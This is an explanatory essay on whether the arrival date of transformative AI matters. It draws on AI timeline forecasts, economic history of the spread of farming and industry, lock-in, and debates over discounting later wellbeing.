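# Does the timing of transformative AI matter?

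## What it means for the date to matter

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or the industrial revolution did. A forecast of when it will arrive is called a timeline. Nobody can name the year with confidence, so a good timeline spreads probability over many years. Researchers argue a great deal about timelines but less about whether the date matters. The date matters if the world would be better or worse, or if anyone should act differently, depending on whether the change came in three years, thirty or a hundred. Whether it does is partly a moral question and partly a practical one, and two people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about it.

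### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) set out to judge how much of the organisation's attention AI deserved. He picked out the most significant developments in history and asked whether anything in a given field could compare with them. The agricultural and industrial revolutions came to mind first, and he thought there was a serious possibility that AI could bring about a transition of the same size.

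Comparing a transition to the industrial revolution requires a lot of judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed test. A system passes if it could fully replace human scientists in developing another technology that then drives such a transition. It also passes if it could do, at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would pass too if they became the main cause of such a transition. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other.

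Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, as Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* explains, whereas two related terms, human-level AI and superintelligence, are defined by what a machine can do. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, can carry out the same range of intellectual tasks as a person. Superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense, greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Transformative AI could come before human-level AI, because a system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, yet be good for little else. Human-level AI could also come first. The Our World in Data article says that human-level AI would certainly transform the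 world, but Karnofsky wrote only that it likely would. His caution seems right, because a machine that matched people at everything might cost too much to run, or the law might keep it out of hospitals and courts, and the ability would then exist for years before the transformation.

It is harder to say how large the change has to be. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Even those that mention the industrial revolution leave unclear what would make another change comparable to it. They proposed that a transformative change must at least be practically irreversible, meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Electricity meets that condition, since an attempt to eliminate it now would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people.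 According to Our World in Data, the researcher Ajeya Cotra preferred a numerical definition, under which transformative AI is software that raises the growth of world output to between 20 and 30 percent a year. At that pace the world economy would double in less than four years.

Most people who encountered Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI took it to mean something much smaller, like the "4th industrial revolution" of business reports. The organisation responded with a chart of six measures of human empowerment and wellbeing across recorded history. The chart shows a much larger change after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the two world wars, or what people have called the second and third industrial revolutions.

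According to a footnote to the same reply, the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, although most of them had yet to happen. The "date" of transformative AI could similarly mean the year a capable system first exists, the year after which nobody can stop its effects, or the year those effects show up in wages and output. These years may be decades apart, and forecasters do not always make clear which one they mean.

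### Four ways a date can matter

The date of transformative AI could matter in itself. Two histories could contain the same lives, pleasures, sufferings and dangers, and differ only in that everything in the second happens fifty years later. Anyone who thinks the first history is better must think that wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later. Some economists build this assumption into their discount rates, and many philosophers reject it. Most people who want AI to arrive earlier or later seem to care instead about something that a different date would change.

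The date might change the chance that the transition to transformative AI goes well. Much of the worry concerns existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. A later date gives researchers more time to learn how to keep powerful AI under control, but it also leaves humanity exposed for longer to the dangers it already faces.

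Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risk from step risk. State risk is danger that builds up with each year spent in a given condition. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to strike the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk, or transition risk, is danger that comes from making a transition, however long the transition takes, and the usual example is the launch of the first superintelligent AI. According to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, people have some reason to end a state risk as soon as they can, but there is no general presumption for or against postponing a risky step. They have a reason to postpone it only if they use the years beforehand to make it safer.

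The entry also suggests that most existential risk comes from step risks, because human activity produces most of the risk and human-made risks tend to be step risks. This inference is too hasty, since the danger of nuclear war is entirely human-made yet accumulates year by year, much as the danger from asteroids does. Anyone who wants to delay AI has to count that kind of danger among the drawbacks of delay.

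A different date would also change who is alive to gain or lose. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence under good control could cure diseases and reverse ageing. If that is right and deaths continued at the present rate, a ten-year delay would mean that superintelligence came too late for about 620 million people.

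Those deaths weigh more heavily against a safer transition on a person-affecting view of morality than on an impersonal one. On the person-affecting view, what matters is what happens to particular people, here the people already alive. If a cure arrives the year after a woman dies, it has failed her, and benefits to people not yet born do not make up for that. On the impersonal view, the wellbeing of everyone who might ever live matters, including people who will exist only if we act in certain ways. Existential risk therefore carries great weight on this view, mainly because extinction would prevent a vast number of later lives.

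In a 2003 paper, Bostrom showed that even very long delays to technology can in theory be best from the impersonal standpoint, if they lower existential risk. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adopts the person-affecting standpoint and tends to favour much shorter waits. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions. In an online discussion of the 2026 paper, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might be one component of a more complex and more plausible view.

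Finally, a date can matter by changing what it makes sense to do now, even if nobody can move the date. A farmer can't influence the first frost but still wants to know when to expect it. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at at least 10 percent. Without that belief, he wrote, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but it would not have ranked so high. A student choosing between a long degree and a job today faces the same kind of decision on a smaller scale, also under an uncertain timeline. These decisions depend on the forecast rather than the true date, so a mistaken forecast can lead to a bad decision years before that date arrives.

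A person can consistently accept one of these claims and reject another. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Such a patient may have no preference between March and September in themselves. But if a more skilful surgeon is due to join the hospital in September, the patient has a good reason to wait, which must be weighed against the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack in the meantime. The date then matters a great deal, but only because it affects the patient's odds of survival. Similarly, someone may believe that a flourishing future is worth exactly as much if it begins in 2130 as if it begins in 2030, and still campaign for delay because they believe delay makes that future more likely.

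### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Older surveys are now of interest mainly because they show how much the answers depend on wording. Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023) describes one that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2018. Most of the AI experts in it estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and on average they gave an even chance by 2061. A smaller group estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which is logically much the same thing. Their average date for an even chance was 77 years later, in 2138.

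Current forecasts also concern different things, and they are far apart. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the views of a panel polled in April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the experts' median year for AGI was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, was 2047. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects much faster progress. In *The avalanche that hit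 math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel predicts that AI will equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Forecasts from Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, fall between Patel's and the panel's. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Patel hosted two weeks later, Erdil gave around a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median year for full automation is 2040.

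Different definitions explain little of the gap between Patel's forecast and the panel's. The panel's milestone, matching a 90th-percentile professional, is easier to reach than Patel's, matching the best expert in every field, yet the panel's date is about twenty years later. Neither milestone is the same as transformative AI. The panel's closest question to that was a separate one about AI's impact by 2040. On average, the experts gave a 24 percent chance to an impact on the scale of agriculture and 11 percent to a larger one. Together that makes 35 percent, compared with roughly 20 percent for AGI by 2039 after allowing for the chance that it does not arrive this century. Averages and medians are not exactly comparable, but the figures fit Karnofsky's point that AI could transform the world without matching people at everything.

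The substantive dispute is about what happens after AI takes over AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They had moved their dates earlier mainly because METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that METR's finding concerns the automation of AI research and does not cover the next stage. Skeptics expect that stage to be slow because AI would need data from fields outside AI research, which may be hard to collect. The objection is fair, but it does not support a date as late as 2050.

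The panel's record is a reason to suspect that its dates are too late. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the poll had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked a wider set of forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. Errors over eighteen months suggest the direction of the error over a quarter of a century, but not its size.

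## What history shows about the date of great changes

The forecasts at the end of the last section are about twenty years apart, which is very little compared with the length of human history. Some people conclude that the date of transformative AI matters little. Farming began in the Near East around 8500 BC, and hardly anyone today wishes it had begun fifty years earlier. If AI changes the world as much as farming did, people in the far future may care just as little whether it came in 2030 or 2080.

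### Fifty years on different scales

Fifty years is a small fraction of human history. It is about 0.02 percent of the 300,000 or so years since the oldest known fossils of our species, and 0.5 percent of the 10,000 years since farming began. But it is more than 60 percent of an eighty-year life, so for most people now over forty, a fifty-year delay would determine whether they live to see the change.

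The share of human history that fifty years takes up depends heavily on how that history is measured. Karnofsky points out in *Forecasting transformative AI* that humans have existed for anything from 50,000 to 5 million years, depending on who counts as human, so the share can vary a hundredfold. History can also be measured in people. At the present rate, about 3 billion people would die in fifty years, which is between 2 and 3 percent of everyone ever born. That is more than a hundred times the share fifty years takes up in a history of 300,000 years, because there were very few people for most of that time.

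These fractions don't measure importance. The Second World War took up about 0.002 percent of our species' existence, but it was still important. To conclude from a small fraction that the date is unimportant, one must also assume that a shift of fifty years would leave everything afterwards the same, only later. (Even then, the loss from a delay might be large, on some estimates of how many people could one day live in space.) That assumption is about cause and effect, so historical evidence bears on it.

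Max Roser and Holden Karnofsky both view AI in the context of a very long past, and neither concludes that its date is unimportant. Roser argues in an article for Our World in Data that technology has transformed the world before and could do so again. A passenger flight would surprise a family of hunter-gatherers from 20,000 years ago. He adds that change used to be slow enough for the tools of a person's childhood to remain central in old age, and that this is no longer true. If so, fifty years now contain far more change than fifty years did in the Stone Age, which is a reason to give recent decades more weight than their length suggests.

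Karnofsky claims that our era is unusual even if the great change is far off. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, everyone alive today is among the earliest people. He thinks it reasonable to expect a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100,000 years, and on a scale of billions of years we live near the beginning whether it takes one century or a thousand. This doesn't imply that an earlier date is better or worse than a later one, but he does think that the sooner transformative AI might arrive, the more important it is to think now about making it go well.

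### Whether an early start lasted

If the date of a great change has no lasting effect, regions that took up farming early should look much like regions that took it up late. Economists have tried to test this.

Olsson and Hibbs (2002), in *Biogeography and Long-Run Economic Development*, tested the geographer Jared Diamond's argument that people in Eurasia farmed sooner because they had more wild plants and animals suited to domestication than people on other continents. In his account, their surplus fed rulers, scribes and craftsmen, whose knowledge built up over thousands of years into a decisive lead. For 112 countries, Olsson and Hibbs counted the heavy-seeded wild grasses and large domesticable mammals known to have lived in that part of the world in prehistory. They left out countries that live mainly on oil and similar wealth, and also the United States, Canada, Australia and New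 Zealand, where European settlers brought their own crops and technology. An index combining the two numbers accounts for almost 40 percent of the variation in the logarithm of income per person in 1997. Predicted income rises from about $1,000 under the worst natural conditions, including climate and geography, to about $8,600 under the best. The actual gap between the poorest and richest countries was nearly sixtyfold.

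This is weaker evidence about dates than it seems. The income comparison uses plants and animals, not the date of farming. Olsson and Hibbs compared natural conditions with farming dates separately, and for only eight regions. Their index takes only seven values across the 112 countries because neighbouring countries share the same prehistoric species. A climate that suited wild wheat may also still help a country today for reasons unrelated to when people first planted it.

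In one mathematical model, a head start lasts because every region spends the same number of years as a farming society before it industrialises. A region that starts farming a thousand years late therefore industrialises a thousand years late. But the model deliberately leaves out borrowing from other regions, and much of a head start disappears when latecomers can copy. Japan took up farming thousands of years after the Near East, yet it industrialised within about a century of Britain, largely by adopting existing machines.

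Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) measured technology directly in *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*. They recorded which technologies the most advanced culture within the modern borders of each of more than a hundred countries had used. They checked 12 technologies for 1000 BC and for the year 0, and 24 for 1500 AD, including ploughs, paper, firearms and ocean-going ships. They then scored each country from 0 to 1 for each date. A score of 0 rather than 1 for 1500 is associated with an income about five times lower in 2002, and the 1500 score accounts for 18 percent of the variation in the logarithm of income. The scores for 1000 BC and the year 0 barely predict income today, although they do predict the scores for 1500.

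The association is much stronger when countries are scored by their people's ancestry instead of their territory. The land that is now the United States scored very low in 1500, but most of its present inhabitants descend from people who lived elsewhere. When Comin and colleagues gave each country the average score of the places its population's ancestors came from, the share of variation explained by technology in 1500 rose to 50 percent. In *Was the poverty of Africa determined in 1000 BC?* (2010), a post for New York University's Development Research Institute, Easterly wrote that technology in 1500 explains 78 percent of the income gap between sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe. "Explains" has its statistical sense here, and Comin and colleagues state in the journal article that the figures don't by themselves establish a cause.

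A plausible cause, though, is that old technology makes new technology easier to adopt. The makers of medieval town clocks, for example, developed skills that were later used to build precision machinery for factories. Yet the same data contain large leads that vanished. In 1000 BC the Middle East scored 0.95 and China 0.9, while Western Europe scored 0.65. By 1500 Western Europe was at 0.94, China at 0.88 and the Middle East at 0.7.

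A later study suggests that an early start can even do harm. Olsson and Paik (2020), in *A Western Reversal Since the Neolithic?*, used carbon dates from 765 archaeological sites to estimate when farming reached each part of Europe, North Africa, the Middle East and southwestern Asia. The average dates range from about 9,700 years ago in Syria to about 5,600 years ago in Denmark. Within this area, a start 1,000 years earlier is associated with about 39 percent lower income per person in 2005. They estimate that Italy's income per person would have been $11,826 instead of $19,386 if farming had arrived there 1,000 years earlier.

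Across the whole world the relationship runs the other way, and 1,000 extra years of farming go with an income roughly 16 percent higher. Both patterns can hold because the broad zone that farmed first is richer on average than the others, even though the earliest farmers within it are now the poorest. The reversal took a long time to appear. In the year 1, the places that had farmed longest were still more densely populated, which is the usual sign of prosperity in that period, but by 1500 they were less so. Someone in Roman times who assessed the effects of early farming would have reached the opposite conclusion from someone today.

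Even if these relationships are causal, over the spans that matter for AI they imply only small differences in income, about as large as a year or so of ordinary economic growth produces. If the relationships scale proportionally, starting farming fifty years earlier would be associated with an income about 2 percent lower within the Western zone, or less than 1 percent higher across the world.

A more basic limit is that all these studies compare regions with one another, so they measure the effect of a region changing earlier or later than its neighbours. If every region had taken up farming fifty years later, the gaps between them would have been the same, and the studies could not have detected the delay. They are therefore more relevant to which country gets transformative AI first than to when the world gets it.

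### A statistical objection

The economist Morgan Kelly doubts that studies tracing present conditions to the distant past have found much. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three simple checks to 25 of these studies, and the effects typically shrank by more than half.

Neighbouring places resemble each other. Rainfall, religion, income and the date of farming all change gradually across a map, so any two of them may be correlated by accident. Conley and Kelly (2024) demonstrated this with artificial data in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each one two numbers, a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome". Nearby towns received similar numbers, but the two sets were unrelated. In a standard test, the relationship between them still looked so strong that it should arise by chance only once in 10,000 tries. In repeated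 simulations, an accidental relationship at least that strong appeared one time in ten.

Conley and Kelly then re-examined a leading result from each of 30 published studies, including the one by Comin and colleagues. That study's original p-value, the probability of a result this strong if no real relationship existed, was 0.002. It rose to 0.83 once they allowed for each country's world region and distance from the equator. A more elaborate method gave 0.23, still well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only 2 of the 30 studies met that threshold under this method.

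The objection is serious, but it doesn't show that the past has no effect. If early technology made Europe rich and left Africa poor, comparing countries only within their own regions removes the difference the analysis should explain. Comin and colleagues have a partial answer. They looked at separate sectors, such as transport and agriculture, after removing whatever affected a country as a whole, and found that a lead in a sector still tended to persist. Conley and Kelly accept that there may be real effects that the available data cannot establish.

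Neither of Olsson's studies was among the 30. Olsson and Paik partly adjusted for the resemblance between neighbours, and they found the same negative relationship among regions inside Italy, Spain and Turkey, though not inside Germany. But farming spread outwards from the Fertile Crescent at a fairly steady speed, so the date it reached a place closely tracks that place's distance from the Fertile Crescent. Their result holds when they replace the archaeological dates with each country's distance from Jericho. They treat this as a sign that the result is robust, but it also means that anything else that changes steadily between Iraq and Denmark could produce the same pattern.

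### Lock-in

The long-history argument depends on the effects of a different date fading over time. They would last if whoever held power during the transition could make arrangements that later generations were unable to change, which writers on the long-term future call lock-in. A transition in 2030 would happen under different governments, companies and laws from one in 2060. If those in power at either date could make their arrangements permanent, a difference of thirty years would still matter millions of years later.

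Weak versions of this have occurred in past societies. Olsson and Paik explain their reversal by suggesting that early farming produced early states whose rulers were good at extracting wealth from their subjects, while places that farmed later built states with more inclusive institutions. They found that 1,000 extra years of farming were associated with a score about 155 points lower on an index of democracy over the twentieth century, on which Switzerland scores 637 and Saudi Arabia minus 605. If this explanation is right, a way of governing lasted for thousands of years.

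Younger rivals overtook the early states. Rulers grew old and died, and they depended on soldiers and officials who could desert them. They also had neighbours beyond their reach who could try something else. Advanced AI might weaken all of these limits. Software doesn't age, and its owner can copy it exactly. Automated surveillance and policing would need fewer loyal people, and a government with a large enough technical lead might have no outside rivals.

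In 2021, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two thirds. If it came, he gave at least an even chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened too, he gave at least an even chance that whatever replaced them could create a galaxy-wide civilisation that stayed stable for billions of years. Multiplied together, these estimates put the chance of all three at about 17 percent or more. They are one person's judgements and no historical data could confirm them, but even a much smaller chance would undermine the claim that the date is a minor detail.

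Lock-in gives people a reason to want an earlier transition if they trust today's leading governments more than those likely to hold power in 2060, and a later one if they trust them less. Forecasting which governments will be trustworthy then is at least as hard as forecasting AI.

### The hinge of history

In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, the philosopher William MacAskill doubted that we are living at the most influential time there will ever be. Some people think we are, often because they expect AI to settle so much. MacAskill compared the influence of different times by how much good a given amount of money or effort can do in each. Part of his case is that there are a great many times, and only one of them can be the most influential.

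Karnofsky puts numbers on a similar argument. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, so the starting probability that a particular one matters most is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the probability falls below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky's own estimate for this century was between 15 and 30 percent. He writes that this argument is close to his biggest past hesitation about the idea that this century matters most.

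He replies, as do several of MacAskill's critics, that our century is not a random draw. Early centuries are special because a civilisation must survive them to have later ones. If the decisive event is the launch of a galaxy-wide civilisation, and it will probably come within the next thousand centuries, each of those centuries starts with about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing it. Recent centuries also look unusual because the world economy has grown more in the last two than in all earlier history, and it cannot keep growing at the present rate for more than about 80 more centuries.

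These points close much of the gap, but Karnofsky's estimate remains more than a hundred times higher than 1 in 1,000, and evidence about AI itself has to justify the difference. Ordinary evidence can justify a change that large. The chance that a stranger has a particular uncommon surname is also tiny, yet most people believe it as soon as the stranger says so. MacAskill's argument is a good reason to want strong evidence about AI, but it does little to justify dismissing the evidence that exists.

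The dispute has only limited bearing on the date. If AI is what makes a century decisive, delaying it by a hundred years would mostly pass that role to later generations. Whether they would handle it better is a separate question.

A change can also be important even though nobody could have steered it beforehand. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, raised this point in his 2018 talk *How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?* The beginning of farming is an example. Olsson and Hibbs, following Diamond, write that the first domesticated wheat probably grew beside latrines, rubbish heaps and cooking places, where people had dropped seeds of their favourite wild grasses. Those people had no way of knowing that farming would lead to kings and taxes, and no means of arranging a better outcome if they had known.

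AI is different because people are building it deliberately and arguing about the consequences in advance. According to Our World in Data, a small group of technologists currently decides how it gets built. This makes it plausible that people could steer its development to some extent, and how much they can may depend on the year transformative AI arrives. Steering may still fail, since each company may feel unable to slow down or change course while its competitors carry on.

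### What two transitions can say about a third

An earlier start to industry would probably have helped individuals more than an earlier start to farming did. Early farmers lived about as well as hunter-gatherers, according to the archaeological work that Olsson and Hibbs cite, because population grew as fast as the food supply. Olsson and Paik (2013), in the working-paper version of their study, cite Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor's finding that by 1500, places that had taken up farming early had denser populations but no higher income per person. A thousand extra years of farming meant more people, all about equally poor. Someone who takes the impersonal view might count that as a gain if those lives were worth living, but it did little for any particular person. Industry eventually raised incomes much faster than population, so if it had come fifty years sooner, many people who lived and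 died poor would probably have been better off. Whether AI will resemble farming or industry in this respect depends on who receives the gains, and neither precedent is enough to determine that.

The record is also too coarse to show the effect of a few decades. Carbon dates for early farming sites commonly have margins of error of fifty years or more, so the whole range of dates now debated for transformative AI would fit within the margin of error for a single site.

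Past trends are an unreliable guide to the date of great changes. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal extraction as a guide to technology in general and, in 1909, predicted that progress would become almost infinitely fast by 2025. Theodore Modis, who prefers curves that level off, expected internet use to settle at around 72 percent of people, but in the United States it has passed 90 percent. Fisher and Severini argue that such models assume much of what they are meant to explain, because the modeler must first decide what kind of curve history follows. Karnofsky discusses a more recent projection of long-run economic growth that implies explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He rightly treats it as a reason to take the possibility seriously and not as a forecast.

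History provides little evidence about existential risk. Humanity survived both transitions, but if either had wiped it out, nobody would be here to study them. Two survivals would be weak evidence anyway, because even if each transition had carried a 30 percent chance of extinction, humanity would have survived both about half the time.

Neither farming nor industry began everywhere at once. Farming began independently in at least six parts of the world over about 6,000 years, and a failure in one did not stop the others. Industry began in Britain, and other countries could watch the results for decades before they built their own mills. If transformative AI spreads across the world within a few years, there may be no region left outside it to learn from the first adopters' mistakes.

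## Whether later wellbeing counts for less

The historical record doesn't settle how much a shift of fifty years would change. If the shift changed nothing but the dates, it would matter only if later wellbeing counts for less. Economists have debated this for about a century, first over how much a country should save and more recently over climate policy, where people pay now for benefits that mostly come decades later.

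### The Ramsey formula

Most of the argument uses a formula that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, derived in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

The discount rate, r, is the lowest yearly return that makes it worthwhile for a government to take a little consumption from people today and invest it for people later. The rate of pure time preference, δ (delta), is the yearly rate at which wellbeing counts for less just because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η (eta) is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. An extra pound does half as much good for someone with twice the income if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

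In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves describes how people can find their own η. They decide the largest loss they would accept when moving money from someone with £50,000 to someone with £20,000. A person who would accept losing up to 60 percent of the money has an η of 1, and one who would accept losing up to 80 percent has an η of about 1.75.

Only δ in the formula discounts wellbeing itself. If g is 2 percent, η is 1 and δ is zero, an extra £1,000 of consumption in fifty years is worth about £370 of consumption today, because the people who receive it will be much richer. But a given amount of wellbeing, such as relief from a day of pain, is worth as much in fifty years as it is now.

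The best-known dispute over these numbers followed the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006. Stern set δ at 0.1 percent, η at 1 and g at 1.3 percent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent. Greaves lists the economist William Nordhaus's figures as 1 percent for δ, 2 for η and 2 percent for g, which gives 5 percent. (Other accounts put Nordhaus's δ at 1.5 percent.) Preventing $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth about $250 today at Stern's rate and less than $8 at Nordhaus's. Stern called for immediate deep cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus favoured small cuts at first and larger ones later.

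On Greaves's figures, pure time preference (δ) accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between the two rates. The rest comes from Nordhaus's assumptions that people will grow richer faster and that extra consumption will do them less good once they are richer. Someone who accepted these assumptions but rejected pure time preference altogether would still discount goods at 4 percent.

Nordhaus also objected that Stern should not have chosen a discount rate on ethical grounds, because markets already show how people trade the present against the future. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, treat market prices and ethics as the two dominant approaches to discounting. Market rates vary, however. Nordhaus cited returns of around 6 percent, but Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, noted that short-term US Treasury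 bills returned an average of 1 percent a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978. A more serious problem is that market rates reflect the choices of people now alive, who are often saving for their own old age, and not those of people who will be born in, say, 2060.

Discounting later wellbeing is easier to justify within one person's life than across generations. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) observes that anyone who wants to satisfy people's preferences must include the unreasonable ones, such as caring about a basketball team or wanting good things sooner. But when one generation gains and another loses, no single person has a preference that covers both the gain and the loss.

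Transformative AI could make the ηg part of the formula very large. If consumption per person grew by 20 percent a year and η were 1, ηg would be 20 percent. It could also be negative. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, point out that unmanaged climate change might leave later people very poor, in which case extra goods could be worth more to them than to us. The same would be true after a disaster with AI. But the formula only suits changes too small to affect the general course of growth. To assess something as large as transformative AI, one has to add up the wellbeing in each possible history and compare the totals. In that comparison, η and g affect how much wellbeing each history contains, and only δ can make the same wellbeing count for less in one year than in another.

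### The same gain in 2035 or 2085

Suppose the same gain in wellbeing could arrive in either 2035 or 2085. If the rate of pure time preference is zero, the gain counts equally at either date. At 1 percent a year, the later gain counts 61 percent as much as the earlier one (1/1.01^50 ≈ 0.61), and at 3 percent it counts 23 percent as much.

Discounting shrinks later losses too. At 3 percent a year, a catastrophe in 2085 counts for less than a quarter as much as the same one in 2035. Pure time preference is therefore a reason to hurry only if one expects the transition to go well, and an equal reason to delay if one expects it to go badly.

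If later wellbeing counts as much as earlier wellbeing, the date of transformative AI can matter only through what it changes. Even then, people alive today may discount their own later years, which would affect the launch date that is best for them.

### The case for counting all years equally

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that the time at which people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness. Ramsey agreed, and called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". On this view, if two people have the same headache and are otherwise alike, curing one in 2085 does as much good as curing the other in 2035. Both men were utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total wellbeing, but John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, also found no grounds for pure time preference, which means valuing something less only because it comes later.

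Someone who doesn't share this intuition might be moved by an argument from the economist Tyler Cowen, which Greaves retells. Sarah could live either in this century or in the next. She would be slightly better off in the next, and everyone else would be equally well off either way. But discounting at 1 percent a year gives wellbeing a century later only 37 percent of the weight, so it ranks the later life far below the earlier one. The case is artificial, since it's doubtful that anyone could be born a century late and still be the same person. Even so, a rule that counts against Sarah's living later, when that would be better for her and worse for nobody, needs some justification.

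Discounting also has strange results for the past. If the weight of wellbeing falls by 1 percent a year, past and future alike, one death in 1526 was as bad as about 145 deaths in 2026, which hardly anyone believes. A defender of discounting can avoid this result by discounting only the future, but then judgements change as time passes. Greaves imagines Ben, who cuts the weight of his enjoyment by 60 percent for each day he has to wait, yet values past and present enjoyment equally. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he wishes he had chosen the two, and he could have predicted this on Monday. Greaves adds that predictable regret is arguably less bad than making a plan one knows one will later try to reverse.

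### Special concern for nearer generations

Most people think it is acceptable for parents to care more about their own children than about strangers. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considered whether we might similarly give each generation less weight than the one before, since the next generation are our children, the one after that our grandchildren, and the tie weakens with each step. Mogensen gives this idea its fullest defence in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* and calls it discounting for kinship.

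A common objection to pure time preference is that people's moral status doesn't depend on when they live. Mogensen replies that caring more about some people doesn't require giving the others a lower moral status. He cares most about his wife, but he doesn't think other people have a lower moral status than she does, or that everyone ought to care most about her.

Parfit objected that even a distant descendant should count for at least as much as a stranger alive today. Mogensen accepts this, and it rules out discounting at a steady rate. At 1.5 percent a year, one person now would count for as much as 1,710 people living 500 years from now. That would be acceptable only if we also valued one of our own relatives above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen thinks would take excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that a future person's weight should never fall below about 1/500 of a present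 person's. A steady rate of 1.5 percent would pass that point after roughly 420 years, so the discounting has to slow and eventually stop.

Another difficulty is that most future people will not be descended from any particular person alive today. Someone in Norway, for example, may be no more closely related to people alive in Bangladesh today than to people who will live there in 2085. Mogensen responds by asking what humanity as a whole has reason to do. Suppose two mothers can rescue two of three drowning children only by working together. Each mother has one child in the water, and the third child is a stranger to both. Together they have most reason to save their own two children, although neither mother individually has any reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger. Everyone alive today might similarly have a shared reason to favour the next generation over later ones. Mogensen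 thinks this shared viewpoint suits problems that need international coordination, including the risks from AI. He admits that he has only sketched the idea, and it's not obvious how a group as loose as humanity can have reasons of its own.

Even if the argument works, it gives very little weight to the date itself. Mogensen says that what matters is how closely we are related to people, and that time is only a proxy for this. A benefit in 2085 would count for less than one in 2035 because the later date means it would go to different people. The weight also eventually levels off, after which it makes no difference whether a benefit reaches our descendants in 3000 or 3050.

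### How much patience demands

The other main argument for pure time preference, from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, is that without it, people today would have to give up far too much. In Arrow's simple version, the world lasts forever and there is an investment that only the first generation can make. Each unit they give up yields a small benefit to every later generation. The total benefit is infinite while their loss is finite, so if all generations count equally, they should keep giving up more until they have almost nothing left.

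Since that investment is plainly unrealistic, Arrow also used one of Ramsey's own models, in which every generation can invest. With no pure time preference, the best share of income to save in this model is 1/η. Arrow relied on estimates that put η at 1.5 or less, which means saving at least two thirds of income. He called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation", concluded that pure time preference must be positive, and tentatively suggested a rate of about 1 percent.

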